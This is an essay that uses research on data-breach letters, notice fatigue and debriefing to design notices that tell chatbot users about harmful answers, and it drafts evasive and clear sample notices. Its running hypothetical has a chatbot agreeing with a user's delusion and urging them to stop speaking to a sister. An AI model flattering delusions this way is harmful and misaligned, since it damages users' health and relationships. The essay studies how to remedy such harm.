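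The median letter was written at a grade 10 reading level, that of a 15- or 16-year-old. Writers are usually advised to aim for grade 7 to 9 when addressing the general public. The gap between the letters and their readers' ability has probably widened since 2018. According to *A Bridge Too Far*, the share of US adults at or below Level 1 in an international literacy survey rose from about 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

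The tenth-grade score seems to come from long words such as "unauthorised" and "notification" rather than from long sentences. The median letter had 1,575 words and 115 sentences, or about 14 words per sentence, although some of those "sentences" may have been headings or addresses.

But the formula doesn't measure whether readers know a word. It penalises "information", which nearly everybody understands, but not "credit freeze", which many people don't understand. In *Beyond Mandatory* (2019), Zou and Schaub describe interviews with 24 people after the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Half of them thought a credit freeze meant freezing their credit cards, when it blocks access to their credit report so that nobody can borrow in their name. Twenty-one thought a fraud alert was a message from their bank about suspicious activity, rather than a note on a credit report that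 tells lenders to be careful.

Zou and colleagues also counted what companies told their customers and what they left out.

| What the company did | Letters (of 161) |
|---|---|
| Hedged with words such as "may" or "likely" | 112 (70%) |
| Stated plainly what had happened and which data was involved | 22 (14%) |
| Wrote that it had no evidence of misuse | 64 (40%) |
| Explained how a criminal might use the data | 9 (6%) |
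| Gave a date for the breach | 103 (64%) |
| Left the credit freeze to an appendix | 118 (73%) |

Some of the hedging must be honest, because a company can't always tell whether a thief opened a particular file. The "no evidence" claim is more misleading, even when true. Most victims of identity theft never learn how the thief got their information, so a company would rarely hear about misuse of the data it lost.

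The median letter recommended eight actions, and one recommended 16. The letters usually gave this advice in long paragraphs, with no indication of which action to take first. Of the 124 companies that offered a free identity-protection service, only 46 highlighted the sign-up deadline with bold type or similar formatting.

### Whether companies hide the worst news

Bisogni's *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) classified the tone of 445 letters from 2014 that four states had published. About 30% were reassuring, 10% were alarming and the rest were neutral. Half of the letters listed possible precautions without urging the customer to take any. None gave the number of people affected, although companies often gave it to the attorney general at about the same time. Bisogni judged that 23% of the letters downplayed the breach, including some that a customer could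 easily mistake for junk mail.

Bisogni also argues that companies were more reassuring when they were more to blame, and measures blame by how often they apologized for each type of breach. The table leaves out six letters in which the cause was unknown or didn't fit a category.

| Cause of the breach | Letters | Company apologised | Reassuring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card fraud | 8 | 100% | 100% |
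| Accidental disclosure | 101 | 52% | 45% |
| Insider | 46 | 52% | 22% |
| Lost or stolen papers or device | 74 | 46% | 41% |
| Hacking or malware | 210 | 30% | 18% |

The danger of each breach, rather than the company's guilt, could explain most of this pattern. An email to the wrong customer is less dangerous than a theft by hackers, so a calmer letter may be accurate. Companies apologised for insider breaches as often as for accidents but reassured customers only half as often. This fits the danger explanation, since an insider usually takes data on purpose. The card fraud letters don't fit, but there were only eight of them. Bisogni's figures show that reassurance is common, but they are weak evidence that guilt causes it.

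Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019) studied whether the severity of a data breach affects how readable the notification letter is, using 512 letters that 281 US companies sent between 2012 and 2015. They scored each breach on a severity scale that runs up to about 10, based on the number of records, the type of data, the source of the breach and what happened to the data. Letters about more severe breaches were longer and used longer words and fewer numbers. They infer that managers may be deliberately making bad news hard to read.

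The differences are small. The severity scale is logarithmic, so a breach one point higher is roughly ten times as bad. Each point added about 5% to the length of the letter, or 28 words in a typical letter of 580, and made the average word 0.3% longer. Jackson and colleagues accept that severe breaches may take more explaining, but they think this unlikely, partly because the effect disappeared when they looked only at the more severe breaches. That result counts at least as much against their own explanation, because managers with the worst news have the most reason to hide it.

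### What the experiments changed

None of these analyses tested readers. Shen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 99 US adults online for *An incident may have resulted in a suspected data compromise*, a 2022 paper presented at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. They showed participants a notice from an imaginary bank that combined passages from real Massachusetts breach letters.

About 13% of the participants cited the phrases "may have happened" and "some of our customers" as signs that the message was perfunctory. Yet participants who believed the breach affected them most often gave as their reason that the bank had contacted them at all. Several thought a bank would admit a breach only if it were serious, apparently unaware that the law requires disclosure. Most had a rough idea of "phishing", the term the bank used for the attack, but on average they mentioned only 1.8 of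 its four main features.

A second passage, in which the bank said it took its duty to protect data "very seriously", made 36% of participants more confident in the bank and 23% less confident. Everyone read the same notice, so the survey can't show whether clearer wording would have worked better.

Flinders University's *Understand 'phishing'?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sky Marsen and Robert Biddle in which some participants read accounts of cyberattacks that used words such as "phishing" and "trojan", while others read the same accounts in literal language. The group given literal language understood significantly more, though both groups made important errors. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. AI companies should probably keep their own insider words, such as "hallucination" and "sycophancy", out of notices.

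*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent trial with consumers. All 1,386 participants were told about real breaches that had exposed their passwords and advised to change them. One group also read about the dangers of leaving the passwords unchanged, another got instructions for changing them, and a third got both.

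The warning alone made people 1.48 times as likely as the control group to say they intended to change the password. The warning and instructions together made them 1.54 times as likely to report having changed it. Both effects are small, and the three versions did not differ significantly from one another. The trial measured intentions and reported actions, not comprehension, so people may have understood the plain recommendation and ignored it.

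Trials of breach notices are rare because it is hard to fake a breach ethically and because companies face legal complications if they send experimental notices. No large trial seems to have compared a complete breach letter with a plain-language version and measured what readers understood.

Much bigger differences appear in trials with website owners. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, contacted the owners of 4,754 websites that had a data-protection fault. Of the owners who were sent a letter from legal researchers presenting the fault as a breach of the law, 76.3% fixed it, compared with 33.9% of those who were sent an email from computer scientists presenting it as a privacy problem. The two messages differed in sender and medium as well as wording, and the owners faced legal liability themselves, unlike a bank's customers. Hennig,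 Veit and colleagues add that results on the best sender and framing for such messages are often inconsistent.

### Why companies write this way, and what rules have changed

Companies fear lawsuits, and they also fear losing customers. Zou and Schaub call the urge to hedge "understandable but misguided", and cite a survey by the research organisation RAND in which only 11% of people left a company after a breach. A company with ten million customers may still worry, since 11% would be 1.1 million people. Clear letters can also cost a company more because, as Bisogni points out, it pays more when a letter persuades more people to phone or sign up for free credit monitoring.

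Some of the vagueness comes from habit. Business-writing textbooks often recommend explaining the background before giving bad news, and 39% of the letters in Bisogni's sample followed that order. The tax preparer Liberty Tax used its whole first paragraph to describe Maryland's notification law before telling customers that someone might have filed tax returns without their consent.

Legal templates make notices longer. In the 2018 sample, 122 of the 161 companies attached a long list of other states' attorneys general, which is no use to somebody in Maryland. They presumably did this so that one letter could satisfy many states' laws.

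Rules on format have worked surprisingly well. Of the 161 Maryland letters, 100 used California's prescribed headings in the prescribed order, though Maryland did not require them, which suggests that one state's template can spread to others. California's requirement for plain language has worked much less well, even though companies that copied the headings were presumably trying to comply with the same law. Zou and Schaub suggest that the law fails to define "plain". Jackson and colleagues quote Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, complaining in 2014 that companies did not seem to have followed advice to make their notices more readable.

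Companies seem to comply with requirements that an official can check at a glance. In the Maryland sample, 94% specified the types of data involved, as state law required, while only 64% gave a breach date, which was optional. This is weak evidence at best, since a company would probably mention the type of data anyway.

Several US states require insurance policies to pass a Flesch readability test, and legislators could easily require the same of notices. But a vague notice can pass. "Something may have gone wrong in some of your chats" scores at a first-grade level and gives the reader almost no information. A chatbot law would do better to prescribe the facts a notice must contain and use a readability score only as a secondary check.

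### Two notices to the same user

Unlike a breach letter, a chatbot notice has to cover which conversations went wrong, what was wrong with them, and what the user might now reconsider.

Suppose for three weeks in March, a chatbot agreed with a user who believed a radio station was sending them secret messages. It also advised the user to stop speaking to a sister who doubted this. Example AI, the imaginary company behind the chatbot, could send an evasive notice modeled on breach letters.

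| Evasive notice | Finding it reflects |
|---|---|
| At Example AI, we take your wellbeing very seriously. | A similar promise lowered the confidence of 23% of readers in the survey by Shen and colleagues. |
| Out of an abundance of caution, we are writing to tell you about a response quality incident that may have affected some of our users. | Zou and colleagues found hedging in 70% of letters. Some readers took "some of our customers" as a sign of a perfunctory notice. |
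| Certain responses may have contained information that was potentially inconsistent with our guidelines. | Only 14% of the Maryland letters stated plainly what had happened and which data was involved. |
| We have no evidence that any user was harmed. | In the same sample, 40% of companies made this kind of claim about misuse. |
| For your own peace of mind, you may wish to review your recent activity and consult the resources listed in Appendix B. | Half of the letters in Bisogni's sample did not urge any action, and 73% of those from Maryland left the credit freeze to an appendix. |

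A clear notice to the same user could use the evidence on what confuses people.

| Clear notice | Finding it reflects |
|---|---|
| From 2 to 23 March, our chatbot told you that a radio station was sending you secret messages. | The bad news comes first, with dates. In Bisogni's sample, 39% of letters began with background, and 36% of the Maryland letters gave no date for the breach. |
| It had no evidence for this and should not have agreed with you. | This names the fault without hedging or jargon. Marsen and Biddle found that literal wording improves understanding. |
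| To see the nine chats, open the app and tap Notices. | One person in the survey by Shen and colleagues could do little about a real breach because the notice didn't identify the card. Others suspected a scam, so this notice has no link to click. |
| The chatbot also told you to stop speaking to your sister because she doubted the messages. | This connects the error to a possible consequence, as only 6% of the Maryland letters did. |
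| Please think again about that, and about anything else you did because of these chats. | Breach letters have no equivalent, because a data thief doesn't change what the customer believes. |
| First, talk to a doctor or someone you trust, because the chatbot could not check whether any of this was real. | One action comes first, with a reason. The median Maryland letter recommended eight, mostly without priorities. |
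| You can also call our staff at any time on the number below. | Only 9% of the letters in Bisogni's sample actively encouraged customers to get in touch. |

The evasive notice scores 10.0 on the grade formula, the same as the median breach letter, and the clear one scores 6.6. Both average between 15 and 16 words per sentence, so nearly all of the difference comes from the clear notice's shorter words. The clear notice is longer, at 107 words against 78, because it contains more facts.

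Its second sentence avoids arguing about the radio station. The company can be sure that its chatbot had no evidence, and the user can accept that without first giving up the belief. Nobody has tested this wording on a real user, so whether it would loosen the belief is unknown.

Some advice for breach letters would be risky in notices about chatbot harm. Zou and colleagues recommend overstating an uncertain danger rather than understating it, because most precautions after a breach are free and sensible anyway. But a chatbot company could harm users by wrongly telling them to rethink a medical decision or a family quarrel. If the company isn't sure that an answer was wrong, it should explain what it doesn't know, even if that means using the word "may".

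Personal detail also creates a privacy problem. Zou and colleagues warn that a tailored breach letter could help a thief if it reached the wrong person. Anyone who saw the clear notice on the user's phone would learn something very private. The company could send a neutral alert and show the full text only after the user logs in. Each case would also need its own notice. The company would probably use a language model to draft them, and someone would need to check that the drafts described the conversations correctly.

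## What recipients do after a notice, and whether repeated notices wear them out

In one survey, 62% of people said they had accepted the free protection that companies offered them after a data breach. But studies of credit files and recorded passwords usually find that between a quarter and a third of people protect themselves, some of them months later. Commentators often blame the low response on notice fatigue, but hardly anyone has tested this.

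### What people say they did

Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016), in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,038 American adults for RAND in spring 2015. Of these, 26% recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Among those who had ever received one, 44% already knew about the breach, usually from the news or a third party such as their bank. People notified about a private chatbot conversation would rarely have learned of the problem from such sources first.

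The 62% figure from this survey is the share of respondents who said they accepted free credit monitoring, a service that alerts people to changes in their credit file. An official at Experian, which sells such services, put the usual share at under 10%. Ablon and colleagues suggest that some respondents misremembered, or had several offers and accepted only one. Experian may also miss some sign-ups, since banks distribute these services too. Still, the gap is too large to treat the 62% as a record of what people did.

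People also overestimate what they will do. In the password trial by Zou and colleagues, 63% of participants intended to change a password that hackers had stolen. In a follow-up two weeks later, 27% reported having changed it, typically within a day. The researchers offered these people a dollar for a screenshot of the confirmation email, but only a quarter sent one, which confirmed a change for about 7% of those who answered the follow-up. Most of the others couldn't find the email or preferred not to share it, so the 27% may well be right.

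The same trial suggests that many people never learn of a breach or forget about it. The breaches in the trial were about five years old on average. Only 7% of participants already knew that the breach had affected them, while 82% did not and the rest were unsure. Some companies may never have sent a notice, and some recipients may have missed theirs in a spam folder or forgotten it.

The 2017 breach at Equifax exposed the details of about 147 million people. *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the 24 people interviewed knew about the breach and did nothing. *Lengthy, Vague, and Inactionable* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20 of the 24 had heard of the breach, but 14 took no protective step. The most common step was to look themselves up on Equifax's website, which ten people did. A credit freeze cost $5 to $10 per bureau in many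 states, and only one person paid for one at all three major credit bureaus after the breach.

These interviews are better evidence about publicity than about notices, because people had to visit a website to find out whether the breach affected them. One participant thought Equifax would contact anyone directly affected, heard nothing, and concluded that everything was fine. If companies had a duty to notify chatbot users about harmful answers, users might similarly come to expect a notice and be reassured when none arrived, including those whose harmful conversations the company never detected.

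### What the records show

The best evidence on recorded behaviour comes from a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax department. Hackers took 3.8 million Social Security numbers, and the breach affected about 81% of the state's residents but very few people elsewhere. In *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, Mikhed and Vogan (2017) could therefore use a random 5% sample of credit files to compare South Carolinians with people in Georgia and North Carolina. Before the breach, people in all three states signed up for fraud protection at similar rates.

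Over the next three quarters, 29% of South Carolinians with a credit file took out a credit watch, a form of credit monitoring that the state offered free for a year. When the breach became public, the odds of taking one out were 48 times higher than in the neighbouring states. The odds of freezing a credit file rose 34-fold, but from almost nothing, and even in some of the most responsive neighbourhoods only a few per cent of people did so.

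The response was also quick, and most of it must have come before any letter arrived. The state announced the breach on 26 October, had 693,000 sign-ups for free monitoring by 7 November, and posted its first letters on 10 December. In the credit files, which cover a 5% sample, the number of people with new credit watches rose by about 40,000 in the last quarter of the year, or roughly 800,000 statewide.

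People in parts of Georgia and North Carolina saw the same television coverage as South Carolinians but barely reacted, even though some forms of protection were free to them too, so a press release might not have worked as well as individual notices. South Carolinians could reasonably assume that the news was about them, because it was about nearly everyone in the state. A news story about harmful chatbot answers would apply to only a small share of users and wouldn't identify them, so it would probably get as little reaction as the coverage did in Georgia and North Carolina.

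Many people don't see news of a breach. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) searched the browsing records of 303 people for pages about six major security incidents, and only 16% had opened one. Of the 59 who very likely had an Equifax credit report, 15 read about the Equifax breach. The records cover a little over half of the participants' browsing, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

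Passwords are easier to track than credit protection, and changing one takes only a few minutes. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used software on home computers to record when people used a new password. Of 63 people with accounts on at least one of nine breached sites, 21 changed their password there after the announcement, two within a month and eight within three months. Some of the 21 might have changed it anyway, and the researchers could not see who had received or read a notice.

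Changing a password did not always solve the problem. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones. The people who changed their password had similar passwords on about 30 other accounts on average, and a thief could break into any of those accounts. Fourteen of the 21 also changed some of these similar passwords within a month, but only about four each. This lowers *w*, the chance that an action works, in the formula for the benefit of a notice.

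A company can get a faster response by sending the warning at the right moment. In February 2019, Google released a browser extension that checked each login against a list of over 4 billion stolen usernames and passwords and warned the user if it found a match. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) reports 316,531 breached logins in 28 days. Users changed the password in 26% of cases and told the extension to ignore the problem in another 26%. In the rest, they had done neither by the end of the period, though some had only just received the warning.

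The 667,716 users had all chosen to install a security tool, so they were probably more careful than average. Even so, 26% within four weeks is far above the 3% who changed their password within a month in the home-computer study.

Email seems to fall somewhere in between. *I'm too busy to reset my LinkedIn password* (Kim et al., 2017) surveyed 249 people who had received a password-reset email from LinkedIn in 2016. About 46% had reset their password, after 26 days on average, according to a summary from LERSSE, one of the researchers' laboratories.

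| Notice or event | Action | Share who acted | Source of the figure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US breach notices up to 2015 | Accepted free credit monitoring | 62% | Survey | Not reported |
| South Carolina breach, 2012 | Took out a credit watch | 29% | Credit files | Mostly within two weeks |
| LinkedIn email, 2016 | Reset password | 46% | Survey | 26 days on average |
| Breaches at nine websites, 2017–18 | Changed password | 33% | Recorded passwords | 13% within three months |
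| Google browser warning, 2019 | Changed password | 26% | Browser data | Within 28 days |
| Prompt about an old breach, 2022 | Changed password | 27% | Follow-up survey | Median of one day |

The theory section used a made-up figure of 10% for the share of recipients who read, understand and act on a notice. The figures above are higher, so 10% may be too pessimistic for a simple task. But changing a password is about the easiest thing a notice can ask for, and it is easier than giving up a belief, calling a doctor or apologising to a sister.

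### Good and bad reasons for doing nothing

Some people who ignore a notice are making a sensible choice. In the password trial, the most common reason for not changing the password was that the person no longer used the account. Many others didn't think they had an account with the site. Among those who thought they had one, 87% logged in once a year or less. Some protected themselves in other ways, such as by deleting the account.

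Many chatbot users would have equally good reasons not to click on a notice. A user may never have believed the answer, or may have asked the question for a novel. A company that judged its notices by clicks would count these users as failures. It would do better to ask a sample of recipients whether they had believed the answer and whether they still did.

In the Equifax interviews, people gave worse reasons for not taking precautions. Five thought thieves would prefer somebody richer, though one of the five was well off. Six were reassured that nothing bad had happened yet, although criminals can use a stolen Social Security number years later. Three admitted that taking one precaution, such as freezing their credit reports, had made them neglect others, such as checking those reports.

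Waiting for visible harm would be especially risky for someone a chatbot has misled about a medicine, because the first sign might be a medical emergency. A user in a delusional spiral may never recognize any sign of harm, because the false belief also shapes how they interpret what happens to them.

### Three kinds of notice fatigue

People use "notice fatigue" for at least three things, which have different causes and need different remedies. One is that fewer people act on each notice. Another is habituation, in which the brain responds less to something a person has seen many times. The third is resignation, the feeling that one's data is already public and that nothing can be done.

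The evidence that people respond less as notices accumulate is weak. A good test would randomly assign people to get many notices or few and then send everyone the same important one, but researchers don't appear to have done this with breach notices. The closest evidence is a correlation in the password trial, where 57% of participants already knew that other breaches had exposed their information. If notices wore people out, these participants should have been less likely to change the password, but Zou and colleagues found no clear difference. The odds that these participants changed it were 0.95 times those of other participants (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.43). People who remember past breaches may also be more security-conscious, which could hide some fatigue.

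A fall in response to repeated notices wouldn't prove fatigue, because some recipients may have already acted. Suppose 1,000 people each receive three breach notices, and at each one, 30% of those who haven't yet frozen their credit do so. The first notice produces 300 freezes, the second 210 and the third 147. The number of freezes falls by about half, even though nobody has become less willing to act. In the RAND survey, one of the main reasons people gave for accepting or declining free monitoring was whether it duplicated a service they already had.

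The South Carolina figures could be misread in the same way. New fraud alerts and freezes fell back to normal within about two quarters, but that doesn't necessarily mean interest faded. A freeze stays in place until the customer lifts it, so those who wanted one had no reason to ask again.

The evidence for habituation is much better. Laboratory researchers have shown people the same computer warning repeatedly while recording their eye movements or scanning their brains, and found that attention drops with repetition. This evidence is causal, since the researchers control how often each warning appears. It's harder to apply to data breach letters, because people in the laboratory see many near-identical warnings in a short time. Ablon and colleagues found that about half of the people who had received a breach notice in the past year had received more than one, and worried that people might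 become desensitised. They did not test whether this had happened, and 77% of respondents were highly satisfied with how the company had handled the breach, which doesn't suggest that notices had worn them out.

Google's engineers designed their extension to limit warning fatigue. It warned users only when a breach had exposed their exact username and password, not when a password was merely weak. But the extension collected no user identifiers, so Thomas and colleagues couldn't tell whether warnings became less effective as a person received more of them.

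Chatbot notices could end up more like the laboratory warnings than breach letters. If demand 10 is taken literally, a heavy user might see a banner several times a week. If every banner had the same colour and opening sentence, the user would soon learn to close it without reading. Opening with the particular error would help only somewhat, because the user would still have to look at the banner to see what it said.

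The evidence for resignation comes mostly from interviews. One participant in the Equifax study, who had a poor credit record, said, "Nobody can hurt me, it's already at the lowest place." That resignation came from money trouble, and sending fewer notices would not have changed it. In the password trial, one person dismissed an old breach partly because their name was already all over the internet. Comments like these show that some people feel resigned, but not that notices cause the feeling or that these people would otherwise have acted.

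Resignation to chatbot errors could even be useful. Someone who decides that chatbots are always making things up may stop following their medical advice, which is one purpose of a notice. But they may also ignore a notice about an answer they acted on months ago, before they became sceptical.

### Whether Kesari's result is evidence of fatigue

Kesari estimated that identity-theft reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies notify people even of low-risk breaches. Notice fatigue is one possible explanation, since the extra letters could have taught people to ignore the important ones. But Kesari had no data on how many notices people received or what they did with them, so the estimate doesn't show that fatigue caused the rise.

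Fatigue also doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. It can do harm only by cancelling protection that notices would have given. Even if the whole benefit of a basic breach law came from customers acting on their letters, fatigue would have to cancel almost nine-tenths of that benefit to produce the rise that Kesari estimated. If part of the benefit came from companies taking more care, fatigue would have to cancel an even larger share of the benefit from letters. It's hard to believe that some extra letters about minor breaches did that, especially when people who knew of earlier breaches were about as likely as others to change their passwords.

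People in states without a threshold may not have received many more letters than people in states with one. In the RAND survey, 43% of respondents in the three states that then had no breach law had received a notice at some point, compared with 51% elsewhere, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ablon and colleagues suggest that companies may notify everyone. If so, a state's threshold would also have a limited effect on how many letters its residents get.

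Other explanations fit the result at least as well, including Kesari's own view that companies improve their security to earn the exemption. To show fatigue, a researcher would need to find that people in states without a threshold were less likely to act on a serious notice than people in states with one, and that the gap grew over the years. Credit files like those from South Carolina could provide that evidence.

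### What gets more people to act

Better wording helps a little. Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues tested messages on 2,024 internet users in five European countries for *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges to improve online security behavior*. Advice on how to reduce a risk improved people's behaviour significantly more than a warning about the consequences. However, that was a simulation, and real accounts take more effort to deal with. In the password trial, even the most effective message only raised the share of people who changed their password from 23% to 31%. In *Response efficacy messages produce stronger passwords* (2025), a trial about creating passwords, neither of the two kinds of message tested had a clear effect on behaviour after four weeks.

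Asking for one easy step probably matters more. South Carolina promoted its free credit monitoring with a dedicated phone number and website, and mentioned credit freezes only in some of its materials. Far more people signed up for monitoring, although a freeze does more to stop a thief from opening an account. Google's warning had one main instruction, "Change your password", and a button for accounts the user didn't care to protect. After the Equifax breach, full protection meant contacting three companies and often paying each of them. These comparisons are consistent with people being more likely to act when the step is easy, but they are not experiments, and South Carolina's heavier promotion of monitoring could also explain why more people chose it.

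A chatbot company could offer users an easy step for many factual errors. A notice about a wrong dose could show the right one and include a button to call a poison helpline. A notice about a wrong legal deadline could give the correct date and link to the court's website. The company should also address what the user may already have done, because someone who has seen the right dose may feel safe and never tell a doctor that they took the wrong one for a month. Some of the Equifax participants had the same false sense of security after a credit freeze.

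The easiest helpful step a notice can offer a user in a delusional spiral may be a way to share it with someone they trust, though no single action will end the spiral. In the Equifax study, four participants learned about their options from a trusted relative, colleague or expert, and all four followed the advice. News reports mostly made people aware of the breach without getting them to act. A company could let users name a trusted person in advance, but the users most attached to the chatbot might be the least likely to do so.

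Automatic protection works even when users ignore a notice. Huh and colleagues describe how companies commonly lock accounts after a password breach until the owner chooses a new password. A thief can't use the old password on a locked account even if the owner never opens the email, although it may still work on other sites where the owner used it. Thomas and colleagues found fewer logins with stolen passwords on popular websites, and think this is partly because large companies reset such passwords themselves.

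An AI company can take several steps of this kind without waiting for the user. It can attach a correction to the faulty answer, where anyone who scrolls back will see it. Many chatbots store facts about a user for later conversations, and the company can delete a false one, such as a note that a radio station is sending the user messages, before the chatbot builds on it again. It can also close the conversation and have any new one start without the old material. These steps prevent further harm from the chatbot even if the user never reads the notice, but they can't replace the notice because they can't remove a belief the user already holds. Deleting a companion chatbot's memories could also distress the user, so the company has a reason to explain the change.

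Delivery inside the product is the easiest of these for a chatbot company to provide. Google's warning appeared while the person was logging in with the stolen password, which is when changing it takes the least effort. A chatbot company could show a notice when the user next opens the app, ideally within the conversation that went wrong. Speed also matters. In the password trial, each additional year since the breach lowered the odds of changing the password by about 11%, so a company that takes months to review old conversations will probably get less response.

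The people who most need a notice may never open the app again, so an in-app notice may not reach them. A user in hospital, or one whose family has taken away their phone, would need an email, a letter or a call. The company may have no contact details for someone who used the chatbot without an account.

Users told Google's extension to ignore 39% of its warnings about adult websites, but only 14% to 27% of its warnings about other types of site. Thomas and colleagues think some of them wanted to keep the site's name out of the extension's list of past warnings. People tell chatbots embarrassing things they would not want a partner to see, so they may dismiss a notice just to get it off the screen. The company could let them hide the notice and read it later, and could avoid counting a quick dismissal as a refusal.

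## Experiments on telling people they were misled

Someone who receives a notice about a chatbot's error may need to give up a false belief, or let go of a feeling that the belief caused. Psychologists have studied how well people can do this for 50 years, partly because they often deceive their own volunteers and have to undo the effects afterwards. Telling people the truth usually weakens a false belief without removing it, and is less effective at relieving hurt feelings.

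### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists call the explanation they give volunteers after an experiment a debriefing. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports the classic test of whether debriefing works. In two experiments, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, which was supposedly a test of social sensitivity. The researchers gave them false scores, having decided at random who would "succeed" and who would "fail".

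The researchers then gave an "outcome" debriefing, which explained that the scores were invented. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) later reported that the volunteers understood and accepted this. They still rated their own ability in line with the false score. People who had watched the whole session, including the debriefing, also kept their first impressions of the volunteers.

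A fuller "process" debriefing, which also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it, worked better and generally removed the volunteers' false beliefs about themselves. A chatbot notice could do something similar in two sentences by explaining that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that an idea may still feel true after its source has turned out to be wrong.

Anderson and colleagues studied why people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. They gave Stanford students case studies of one successful and one failed firefighter. Some students read cases implying that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases implying the opposite. Each student wrote a page explaining the link, and the researchers then told two-thirds of them that the cases were fictitious. All the students estimated how much more often successful firefighters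 would choose the risky option than failed ones would. Among students who weren't told, the two groups' average answers were 66 percentage points apart. Among those who were told, the gap was 37 points, so more than half of the effect remained.

A second experiment, in which only some students wrote an explanation, suggested that explaining a belief helps to preserve it. The explanation still sounds plausible after the original evidence is withdrawn. A user in a delusional spiral may have spent weeks building explanations, many of them supplied by a chatbot, and will still have that reasoning if the company withdraws the chatbot's statements.

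### Correcting false news

More recent experiments resemble a notice about a factual error. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) reports an experiment from May 2020 in which volunteers recruited through an Irish news site saw a mix of true and invented stories about COVID-19. One invented story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for misusing Facebook data. Right after the experiment, the researchers showed each volunteer the fake stories again, explained that the research team had invented them, and gave correct information on the same subjects.

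A week later, 1,547 volunteers answered more questions. They claimed to remember 7.25% of the fake stories from real life, down from 12%, and their average rating of the stories' truthfulness had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. The stories no longer affected what people planned to do about their health, although the original effects had been small. Even after a second debriefing, 22% still believed the story about the app, compared with 5% to 7% for each of the others. Greene and Murphy had good ethical reasons to debrief everyone, but this left no comparison group, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the improvement.

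*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) did have comparison groups, and its results were less encouraging. Reading vaccine misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who then read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had never seen the misinformation. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. Debriefings worked more reliably on harmless myths, such as that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

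The researchers then wrote a stronger version of the debriefing, which gave a detailed fact-check early on and made people click a button to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments with a combined 4,772 people, this raised the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The gain is impressive, but people could also tell from the button which answer the researchers wanted. Clayton and colleagues call for longer studies of whether people sincerely changed their minds.

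A similar button might work well for correcting a wrong drug dose, since it would make the user stop and read the right one. It would work much less well for a delusional spiral, because a user who wanted to get back to the chatbot could click "I affirm" without believing the correction. Companies might also like the button because a recorded click would help them argue in court that they had warned the user.

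### Feelings are harder to correct than facts

A chatbot can also leave someone feeling worthless or suspicious of their family. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) tested whether debriefing repairs that kind of harm. In some of the experiments, German students received ratings in which two other participants supposedly found them unintelligent and unattractive and did not want to meet them. In others, the students were led to believe they had failed an intelligence test.

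Across four experiments, the false bad news lowered students' well-being by 0.65 standard deviations. After a written debriefing, their well-being was still 0.55 standard deviations below the comparison group's. In a direct comparison, debriefed students' well-being was 0.22 standard deviations higher than that of undebriefed students, a small benefit. Explaining the deception in person, or having students also write about a time they had helped someone, partly restored their mood in one experiment but not in another.

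Another of the experiments measured how readily students saw hostility in other people's behaviour. The insulting ratings raised this by 0.60 standard deviations without a debriefing and by 0.63 with one, so learning the truth made no measurable difference. Similarly, a user told by a chatbot that their sister is working against them might accept that the chatbot had no grounds for saying so and still be wary of her.

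Most of the students also answered questions a day or two later. Those who had received bad news still had more negative thoughts about the experiment, but the questions covered how much they liked the study and the experimenter, so some of this may have been justified annoyance. A chatbot user who gets a notice may similarly end up angry with the company, which isn't necessarily a harm.

Debriefing can also succeed with very personal beliefs. *Unringing the bell* (2024) followed people after researchers had tried, with a relative's help, to convince them that they got lost in a shopping centre at age five. The researchers explained the deception over a video call and describe the debriefing as successful. Most chatbot companies would find it hard to offer every affected user a video call, but they could offer one in the worst cases.

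### How much a correction usually achieves

Hundreds of experiments have tested corrections to misinformation, and several meta-analyses pool their results. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after a correction.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how well corrections work. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and holding a more accurate belief when researchers had invented the misinformation, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Squaring these correlations shows that corrections accounted for about 23% and 2% of the variation in belief, respectively. A wrong drug dose given by a chatbot resembles the invented misinformation, because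 the user has usually just seen it and has no attachment to it. A conspiracy theory that the user brought to the chatbot is more like real-world misinformation.

In the widely cited *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) pooled 205 results from 60,861 people and found that corrections had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. This seemed to show that corrections about science don't work at all. But Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the average mixed two different things.

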